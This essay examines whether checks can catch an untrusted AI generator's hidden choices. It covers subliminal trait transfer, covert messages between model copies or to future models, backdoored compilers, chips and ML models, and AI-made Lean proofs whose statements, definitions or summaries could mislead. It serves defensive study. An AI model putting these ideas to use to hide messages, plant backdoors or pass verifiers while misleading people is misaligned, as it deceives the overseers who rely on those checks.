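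Examining all the lists together reveals more than checking them one by one. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) added a known steering vector to a teacher model and collected the number lists it produced. They then kept the original model's parameters fixed and searched for the vector that best reproduced the whole collection. The vector they found closely matched the one they had used, and adding it to the model led the model to describe the hidden bias in words. An auditor with the original model and enough of the generator's output might therefore recover a bias that no filter for single lists could catch. Nobody has shown that this would work against a generator trying to hide a message.

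Subliminal learning needs no intent. The researchers told the teacher what to like but didn't ask it to pass that on. The result is also crude compared with a deliberate code. Picking one animal out of 30 takes about five bits, while 10,000 number lists could carry around a million. Zhao and Zhong found that in three-quarters of their tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, so a teacher that likes emerald may increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Amjith and colleagues found that students of a cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal they loved 39 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for students of a cat-loving teacher. With the color crimson, however, students did pick up whether the teacher loved or hated it.

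The traits can be more serious than a favorite animal. Morgulis and Hewitt made students more likely to produce phrases such as "AI is superior to humans", though the probability stayed low. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Who could read the message?

One might reply that a hidden message is harmless unless someone can read it. The prisoners can agree on a code before the warden separates them, but an AI system answering a stranger's question may have had no chance to agree on one with its reader.

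This reply is good when the only readers are people who have no arrangement with the generator, but weaker when the reader is another copy of the same AI system. Two copies start with the same parameters, so each may be able to work out which code the other would choose. Subliminal learning somewhat supports this worry, because the student picks up the teacher's preference without any agreement. But the student does so through training, not by reading a message and acting on it.

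There is a little evidence that training isn't always necessary. Amjith and colleagues cite earlier work in which making a model more likely to say "owl" also made it more likely to say "087", and putting "087" in a prompt could make it favor owls. This effect is much simpler than one copy sending another a plan, which none of these experiments tested.

Some channels don't require a shared secret. Anderson and colleagues showed that for certain choices of the prime p, anyone who knows about the channel can recover part of what an ElGamal signer hides in t. A prime from the first draft of the US Digital Signature Algorithm would have given ElGamal signatures a public channel of about 352 bits, but the algorithm itself used the prime in a way that avoided this.

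A hidden message can also be meant for a model that doesn't exist yet. A proof in a public library may become training data for models built years later, perhaps including successors of the model that wrote it.

The asker can still get some protection by controlling who receives the answers. Keeping the answers away from other copies of the generator removes the most likely reader of a hidden message. If the answers must be used as training data, using them only to train models built on a different base model should weaken any accidental transfer, but it wouldn't stop a deliberate message to a reader who already knows the code.

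## What do backdoored compilers, chips and source code teach?

A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets whoever planted it bypass a system's normal controls. Researchers have planted backdoors in compilers, chips and trained models to see whether inspection would catch them, and attackers have tried to plant them in widely used software. These cases are the closest precedents for an untrusted AI whose work passes a check.

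Many of the altered products broke their specification, and the inspectors missed it because they examined only part of the product or tried only some inputs. A complete check would have caught them. A few products met every stated requirement, and only those used choices the specification left open.

### A compiler that preserves its own backdoor

People write programs as source code, which they can read. A compiler translates the source into an executable, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Security reviewers usually read the source and assume that the executable does the same thing.

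Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that this assumption can fail in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He starts with a harmless example. C programmers write \v for the vertical tab, a character whose number is 11. The C compiler is itself a C program, and its source can define \v in terms of itself, by telling the compiler to produce \v when it reads \v. This works as long as the compiler's existing executable already contains the number 11. Somebody once had to type the number into the source, but they could delete it after compiling that version. Each new compiler then gets the number from the executable that compiled it, although the number no longer appears in the source.

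A backdoor can persist after its source code is removed. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he knew. A second alteration made the compiler add both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then restore the original source. Anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, but recompiling everything from it with the altered compiler would reproduce the backdoor.

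Thompson had read of the possibility in an Air Force review of the Multics operating system, but he could not find the document again and asked his readers for the reference. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the idea to Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who pointed out in 1974 that a trap door in the Multics compiler could maintain itself because the compiler was written in the language it compiled. Wheeler also reports that Thompson tried his backdoored compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed.

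### Compiling twice

A backdoored compiler is hard to expose by compiling its source with a different compiler and comparing the two executables. Two good compilers almost never produce the same instructions, and no general method can decide whether two different executables always behave alike.

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, gets around this by compiling a second time. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short online post in 1998. In the simplest case, the supplier says the compiler produced the suspect executable, A, by compiling its own source code, s. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, from a different origin.

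1. Compile s with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the tester doesn't yet know exactly how the supplier built A.
2. Compile s with T. This gives a new executable, called stage 1. Its instructions differ from A's, but it should behave like A, since both are translations of s.
3. Compile s again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

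If A was faithfully built from its source, s, then A and stage 1 are two versions of the same program and must give the same output for the same input. Given s, A produces A and stage 1 produces stage 2, so A and stage 2 must match. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, the source doesn't contain it and T doesn't add it, so stage 2 lacks it and the comparison fails.

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that a match means the executable does what its source specifies, if the compiler T translates s correctly and neither T nor the other tools contain a backdoor that affects this test. T can otherwise be slow, faulty or even malicious. An honest compiler passes only if it is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. To escape detection, an attacker has to corrupt T in a matching way, and the tester can make this harder by repeating the test with several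 compilers or keeping T secret.

The first mismatches Wheeler found had innocent causes. A small C compiler called tcc failed the comparison because of two unused bytes it never set and a bug that made it choose longer forms of some instructions. Once he had worked around both, the results matched exactly. He then tested two Lisp compilers, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Only the corrupted one failed, and the differences showed code that looked for a login program.

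Finally, he applied the method to GCC, a widely used C compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. The results matched exactly, but only after he corrected the build process, which had reused an old library that its documentation said it would rebuild. He also had to build his own copy of GCC, because the makers of Fedora Linux hadn't recorded enough information to recreate theirs. The test therefore showed that the method works on a large compiler, but it didn't show whether the copies people were using were clean.

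### Reproducible builds

A distributor can cheat more simply by compiling altered source, since most people download executables instead of compiling them. A build is *reproducible* if compiling the same source in the same specified environment always gives a bit-for-bit identical executable. Independent parties can then check a download by compiling the source and comparing the results, as *Reproducible Builds* (2021) describes.

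Ordinary builds often vary for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp in the output. According to *Lila* (2026), members of the community behind Debian, another version of Linux, started a project in 2015 to remove these variations. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found that reproducible builds are feasible for very large collections of software.

Both remedies take away the distributor's choice of executable. A source program has countless correct translations, and it is very hard to check that a given executable is one of them. It is easy to check instead that the executable exactly matches the one an agreed procedure produces.

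If every builder uses the same corrupted compiler, their results will match. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) therefore recommends combining reproducible builds with bootstrappable ones, which build all the tools from a very small starting program that people can inspect. Somebody must also compare the results. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) warns that reproducibility alone doesn't protect users, and that very few independent verifiers exist.

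### When the source itself is malicious

Neither remedy helps if the backdoor is in the source. The Underhanded C Contest, first held in 2005, invited programmers to write code that looks innocent to a reader but does something harmful. Wheeler cites the contest, along with a real attack on the Linux kernel in 2003, as evidence that reviewers can miss malicious code. The attacker inserted a line that seemed to test whether a user was the administrator. It had one equals sign where a test needs two, so it made the user the administrator. Developers caught it because the line appeared in a secondary copy of the code but not in the main one.

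In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, looked into why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He found a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. The project's repository was public, but the attacker had disguised the harmful code as test data and put a script needed to activate it only in the packaged releases. A reproducible build from one of those releases would have reproduced the backdoor. Distributors can avoid such a script by building from the repository, or by checking that a release contains nothing that isn't in the repository, but they would still have to examine the supposed test data.

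### Chips that pass their tests

Most chip companies send finished designs to outside factories because building a factory costs billions of dollars. A factory could therefore add a *hardware trojan*, a malicious change to a chip, after the designers have checked their work. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how well such a change could be hidden, though at the time nobody had found one in practice.

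Researchers altered two chip designs without changing the visible layout of the circuits. One was the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which should produce secret keys that are equally likely to be any of 2^128 values. The altered version could leave only 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion, which is few enough for a computer to try them all.

Three kinds of inspection missed this:

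- The chip's built-in self-test runs the generator on a fixed input and compares a short summary of the output with a stored value. This catches manufacturing defects, but not a change by someone who knows the test.
- NIST publishes statistical tests that look for patterns in random numbers. The generator scrambles its output so well that no pattern shows, even when few of the underlying bits are random.
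- Optical inspection compares photographs of the chip with the design, but it reliably shows only some features, and the change wasn't among them.

The second design was an encryption circuit. The altered version gives the correct output for every input, so it passes any test of its outputs. But someone who knows what to measure can learn the secret key from its power consumption. The altered circuit resisted many common attacks that use power measurements, so a tester who tried those might have concluded that it was secure.

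Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, found that such changes are easier to see than Becker and colleagues had assumed. They built a chip on the same principle and saw the differences with an electron microscope. However, they had to photograph an additional layer of the chip, which can take up to 16 times as many images as an ordinary layer.

Yang, Hicks and colleagues went further in *A2* (2016) and manufactured a working processor with a backdoor. The change can be as small as a single gate, one of a chip's basic logic elements. A program that performs an unusual sequence of operations triggers the backdoor and gains full control of the machine. The designers' verification covered the digital design, which was correct, so it couldn't catch the change. Tests on a finished chip can try only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, and a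 varied set of ordinary programs never triggered the backdoor. Power and timing measurements can expose larger backdoors, but this one was probably too small for them to detect.

Another defense is to compare a suspect chip with one known to be good, but Becker and colleagues question where anyone would get such a chip.

Testing can miss many flaws even when the tester has the whole design. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, planted 124 security flaws in 31 hardware designs and used formal tools to prove that each altered design behaved differently from the correct one. Their best automated test run, which didn't use AI, caught 78 of the flaws. It was twice as long as the previous one but caught only three more. The formal comparison exposed all 124, but it requires a correct design to compare with and can't detect changes made later at the factory.

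### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A complete check of a trained AI model is harder to define, because nobody specifies what each part of the model should do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications. The company wants a secret key that would let it sell approvals. With the key, it could reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested.

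Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main theorems. The first applies to every training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The company adds a component to the model that looks for a valid digital signature in minor details of the application and changes the decision if it finds one. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such a signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree, though someone who examined the model's internal structure might notice the extra component.

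The second theorem covers inspectors who can see everything, including the training data and all the model's internal numbers, but it applies only to some simple kinds of model. One kind makes its decision from the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where x is the application written as a list of numbers. The training method draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and then learns the weights wᵢ from the data. The company follows this method exactly, except that it draws its random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to x then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision.

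No efficient test can distinguish these numbers from honestly generated ones if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption.

The backdoor would still be there even if the company proved that it ran the agreed training program on the bank's data. To prevent this, the bank could supply the random numbers itself, or several parties could generate them together. That works if the company only provides computing power, but Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the bank is also paying for expertise in how to train the model.

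The second theorem doesn't cover large modern models, because training adjusts their initial random numbers and might remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The backdoor is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

An attacker with less control can't hide a backdoor this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who influences training only through the labels on the examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger the backdoor. If training on those examples teaches the model the trigger rule, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on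 four language models, attacker and defender succeeded or failed together. But a real defender may have no examples of the trigger, and the result doesn't cover an attacker who also picks the random numbers used in training or edits the model directly. An untrusted AI that trained a model for its users could do both.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain that a user might remove a backdoor that no one can detect, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

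They illustrate the method with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and relies on the identity

x + y = (x + u) + (y − u).

The user asks the program for x + u, then for y − u, and then for the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common total, which is almost certainly correct, without ever finding out which inputs were bad.

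Goldwasser and colleagues prove that related methods work on AI models when the true answers are close to a simple mathematical form, such as a linear function or a polynomial. The methods work however malicious the model is, provided it is accurate on average, which the user can test. The cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the maker added a backdoor. Nobody has shown that loan decisions, or most other tasks people give to AI, have such a simple form.

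### Which cases are leftover choice?

| Case | What inspectors checked | Would a complete check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | Source code | Yes, the executable doesn't do what the source specifies |
| xz | Readable files in the repository | Yes, given a specification of who may log in |
| Random-number generator | Self-test, output statistics, photographs | Yes, its logic differs from the design |
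| Yang and colleagues' processor | Digital design, sample programs | Yes, it gives programs powers that the design denies them |
| Encryption circuit | Outputs | No, if the specification covers only outputs |
| Loan models | Accuracy, and for the second model also the data and training program | No, if the bank specified nothing else |

The encryption circuit and the loan models are the cases of leftover choice, though the circuit is borderline. It used a type of logic meant to prevent leaks through power consumption, so a buyer could reasonably say the specification should have mentioned such leaks.

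A stricter specification doesn't necessarily help the bank. It could require that tiny changes to an application never reverse the decision, and both loan models would violate that rule. But no efficient test can distinguish the second model from an honestly trained one, so the bank couldn't practically enforce the rule against it. The bank can't tell from the random numbers how the company chose them, as with the unexplained seeds behind elliptic curves.

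Formal verification is stronger than the other cases suggest. A backdoor triggered by a rare input can pass tests, but a proof about a program covers every input, so the backdoor can't violate the proved property. Thompson's problem returns if people verify the source code and then compile it with an untrusted compiler. Compilers with their own correctness proofs, such as CompCert, help reduce that risk.

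The precedents apply more directly when people rely on tests instead of proofs. The chip's self-test and the bank's accuracy measurements are good at finding accidental faults, but they failed against producers who knew what the tests measured. An AI system that knows how people will test its work has the same advantage.

The best defenses in these cases are also hard to transfer to AI. Diverse double-compiling and reproducible builds work because the source and an agreed procedure determine every bit of the correct result, so any difference needs an explanation. Nothing comparable determines which proof an AI should return for a theorem, or which program for a specification. A different proof from a second system wouldn't be evidence that either system had cheated.

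## What is lost when a correct proof or program cannot be understood?

A generator's choices can also determine whether people can follow its answer. Mathematicians once had little reason to worry about this, because they had to understand a proof before they could trust it. That can take months or years for a new result, as Anthropic notes. Now a machine can check the proof, so a proof that nobody can follow passes as easily as a clear one.

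### Proofs too long to read

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer checked in over 1,000 hours. Many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could check by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) mentions that the theorem now also has a formal proof. The formal proof settled doubts about the original computer program, but it didn't give a simple reason why four colors are enough.

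In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to find out whether whole numbers can be colored red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one color. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form such a triple because 3² + 4² = 5². The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored this way, but those from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The proof that they cannot takes up about 200 terabytes, and its only explanation for why coloring becomes impossible at 7,825 is that every possibility fails.

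Nobody knew a short proof of either result. The next famous proof that was too long to read was long mostly because nobody had tried to shorten it.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part ½. These zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this hypothesis and a generalized version of it, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude.

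The proof consists of 175,187 Lean files with 17,374,215 lines in total, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code. Two of the files state everything that the proof is supposed to show. Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that only one file contained any comments.

Alpöge published no paper explaining the argument. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), he had tried an AI-written version in ordinary language, but called it a "travesty of 'slop'" and said it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that the page count was a joke. In a post on X quoted in Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, "so I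 went off the Lean to lengthmaxx", and guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

The joke was about the written version, not the Lean code. But Alpöge conceded that the code was full of garbage, while noting that it compiled, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news report.

Volunteers soon tried to shorten the code. Jay reports that deleting everything the final theorem didn't use would have removed at most about 8 percent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that other efforts by the Lean community cut the code by about a fifth. The final argument made up 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest built the mathematical tools it needed, so shortening the proof much further meant finding shorter ways to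 build them.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude's help, released a readable edition with about 300,000 lines of code and a compact one with about 76,000, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine, while the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the original and the compact edition, and both passed. They prove the same five theorems, with identical statements.

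Verification therefore left the proof's length and readability open. Alpöge and Claude made those choices in a hurry, and there is no sign that they were hiding anything. But a generator could have returned the same 17 million lines to discourage readers, and the proof would still have passed. It could also have hidden a message in the files. A single free yes-or-no choice in each file would carry 175,187 bits, enough for about 3,500 words of English.

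### Four questions about a checked proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published a guide to judging such claims on his blog, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He proposed asking four questions, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
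2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Somebody has to read the formal statement to answer the first question. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The question was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted.

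Answering the second question involves some risk, because Lean source code can run other programs while it compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he compiled it in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

Asking the third question guards against tricks such as adding an extra axiom, which Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, gives as an example of a "cheat". For the fourth, the usual precaution is to run several independent checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, went further and wrote a checker with a formal proof of its correctness. He said he had never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless told to.

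The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to the first three questions a day after Alpöge's release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. On the fourth, several checkers had accepted an inert export of the proof, including two checkers with proofs of their own correctness.

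Buzzard wrote his questions with a different release in mind, the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published on October 6 with the company itself named as the author. OpenAI said its models spent an average of three hours on each result. Fewer than half the papers came with Lean code, and for many of those nobody had yet run Buzzard's tests, though he saw no reason to expect failures. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

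The first question becomes much harder when the statement needs new definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. He considers the proof's success by far the best evidence that the definitions are right.

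That is reasonable evidence against honest mistakes, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. It is much weaker evidence against an untrusted generator, which could choose a slightly wrong definition because it makes the theorem easier to prove. People can know what a proof establishes without reading the proof, but if they don't read the statement either, they let the generator choose which property is checked.

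### Is proof a social process?

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that machine-checked proofs of programs would never give people the confidence that mathematicians have in theorems. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result in their own work, and they tend to find mistakes as they do so. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis thought formal proofs of programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this.

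In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that pass in Lean, but thinks that believing them is basically an appeal to authority. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean automates the skeptic's part, so a person who reads only Lean's result never has to be convinced by the proof itself.

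Hales, by contrast, values mathematics above all for its reliability, and he has seen the social process of checking proofs fall short. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees could say only that they were 99 percent certain it was correct, so he led a project to produce a formal proof of the conjecture. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available, though he expects that extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof will take years.

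On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems. McBurnett (2026) recounts in *After the heroes* that a project of about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the proof into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

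The certificate is therefore better evidence of a theorem's truth than a readable proof is. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read the formal proofs, but nobody needs to, because experts can examine the statement and the checkers, which are both far shorter. The social process did take place in November, when the volunteers examined the statement and ran the checks.

Buzzard said of a proof that he and others did not yet understand, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". For many mathematicians, explaining why a theorem is true is a large part of what a proof is for. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding, and that they lose value as a proxy when they can be produced without it.

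Proofs can vary greatly in how much understanding they provide. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. One shows that the equations for an ideal fluid can break down in finite time, and its proof is written for people to read. Another shows the same for a fluid with friction. Its paper has a clear general strategy but needs more work before it is a properly written proof. The third, on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, existed only in Lean. All three came with Lean proofs, so a passed check would not distinguish between them.

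### Getting the understanding back

People can sometimes work out an AI's argument afterward. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a faster method for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The obvious methods take time proportional to about n² for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had widely assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Strengthening a proof usually requires finding a step that is weaker than it needs to be, so their improvements are good evidence that they understood it.

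Tao considers this kind of work the most valuable part of mathematics. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he describes the stage at which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several Lean projects that build on OpenAI's October results. One used a result related to the Riemann hypothesis to prove facts about a different kind of number, which requires only the theorem's statement. Two others extended OpenAI's result about the speed of matrix multiplication from complex numbers to other number systems. To do that, somebody usually has to find out which steps of the proof depend on the complex numbers. An AI system could also do this without the people who asked for it understanding the proof any better.

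The Riemann proof has been hard to understand. Dehaye found that more than 2,000 changes made after the readable edition appeared had barely affected the proof's length. He suspects the effort is stuck and needs a new idea. At one point the proof uses a positive number without working out its value. The theorem evidently doesn't need the value, but Dehaye thinks something is missing there. He had been working on a shorter version himself, so he isn't a neutral judge of the existing one's elegance.

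### What a reader notices in a program

Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts its unpaid bills by due date. The specification requires the output to contain the same bills as the input, in date order, but allows bills due on the same day to come in any order. The company pays from the top of the list when cash is short, so a program could pass the check and still favor one supplier by always putting that supplier's bills first among those due on the same day.

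A specification rules out only what its author thought of, but a reader can notice problems nobody anticipated. If the program mentions the supplier by name, anyone who reads it will ask why. The same reader might see that the program copies the bills to another computer, or that it would take hours on a long list.

Reading is better at catching honest mistakes and clumsy sabotage than at catching a careful adversary. For example, the generator could order bills due on the same day by account number because the favored supplier has the lowest one. The rule looks ordinary, and the generator could justify it as easily as the dishonest official could justify his choice of elliptic curves. The backdoor in xz also showed how much reviewers can miss.

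An unreadable program also makes its users depend on whoever wrote it. Companies often need to change their software, for instance when a tax rule changes. If nobody on the staff understands the program, the company must ask the generator for a new version, and each time the generator can choose again among all the programs that meet the specification.

### When an AI writes the explanation

One remedy is to ask an AI system for a simpler version or a summary. Lean checks a simpler formal proof again, so readers can safely accept it as evidence that the theorem is true. But only about 300,000 of the roughly 477,000 lines in the readable edition of the Riemann proof are code. The rest includes a great deal of documentation, which most readers will rely on, and Lean's kernel doesn't check whether it describes the proof correctly.

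Rubinstein had Claude, Codex and Gemini write a 265-page guide, which was ready two days after Alpöge's release. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, doesn't fully prove any of them, and identifies the steps it takes from the Lean code. McBurnett mentions a 73-page account that Claude drafted under the direction of Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University. That account also identifies what it takes on trust, so readers of either document can at least see which steps are left unexplained.

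Tao calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed" because it tends to dwell on trivialities and rush past the interesting parts. In its long written version of the Riemann proof, Claude began the first theorem by noting that a number other than ½ must be greater or less than ½. Automatic summaries can also conflict on basic facts. In the online map of the Lean code, a simple classifier guesses each file's area of mathematics, and its guess matches a language model's reading only about half the time.

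These are ordinary errors, but a summary also lets an untrusted generator choose which steps to present as central and which to dismiss as routine. It can steer readers away from particular steps without saying anything false. If the same model wrote the proof, it can leave the same thing unexplained in both the proof and the summary. Using models from several companies, as Rubinstein did, makes this harder.

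Readers can test an explanation by trying to use it. If it shows why a proof works, they should be able to adapt the argument to a similar problem or find a shorter proof, and Lean can check the result. Within ten days of Alpöge's release, Axiom had extended his method to another version of the Riemann hypothesis, though its result depends on three published theorems that it hasn't formalized. But Axiom builds AI systems that prove theorems, so another AI may have used the method without any person understanding it.

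## How can a correct result be presented misleadingly?

Most people don't read a checked proof or program. They read the title, summary, explanation or recommendation that comes with it. The verifier doesn't check this text, so a generator that produces a correct proof can still mislead people about what it proved, why it is true or what they should do about it.

A title alone can make a correct result misleading. One of the OpenAI papers whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, without any restrictions. Buzzard notes on Xena that the main theorem in the code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who sees the title and hears that the paper comes with Lean code could easily think the code proves the conjecture.

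### When the checked proof is a different proof

Many AI-assisted results now come with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Having an AI translate the written proof into Lean is called autoformalization. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that a successful translation may not confirm the written proof, though people tend to assume it does.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a flawed argument to write in Lean. The argument was that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and both factors are nonnegative. The conclusion is true, but p(x) actually equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct factorization instead, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who knew only that the code compiled might conclude that Lean had accepted the flawed argument.

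In a second test, the written proof was correct, but the model replaced it with a different correct proof. According to Bastounis and colleagues, this happens because the AI keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written proof contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

They found the same problem in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction, can break down in finite time. One step, Lemma 8.6, bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control m derivatives of that solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest results in the Lean code use m + 5. The paper's proof adds up terms of the form 1/(1 + |k|)³ over a two-dimensional grid. The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead, which requires one more derivative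 of the input and so makes its bound weaker.

The second mismatch is in a bound on the effects of pressure. The written bound depends on a single measure of how far apart two solutions are. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply the difference between them varies in space, and the code proves it in a different way.

Neither mismatch makes the theorem false. Lean checked a complete proof of it, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. The extra derivative matters little to someone who cares only about the theorem, but it matters more to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work, because no machine has checked the stronger bound printed there. A dishonest generator could exploit this by putting a false lemma in the written paper and leaving it out of the code.

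People can check a formal translation of a proof step by step. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) compares three Lean proofs of the proposition in Euclid's *Elements* that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Lean accepts all three, but only one follows Euclid's reasoning line by line. The paper proposes that human experts compare each formal step with the written one, while Lean checks that the steps are sound. This method exposed gaps in the *Elements* and its translations, including a reference to the wrong proposition. But experts must read every step, which few would do for a proof with millions of lines.

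Leaving the comparison to AI has gone badly at least once. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta had reported formalizing 56 percent of that book's target statements, but McCarthy couldn't find one formalization without a fatal error.

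### Is faithful translation impossible?

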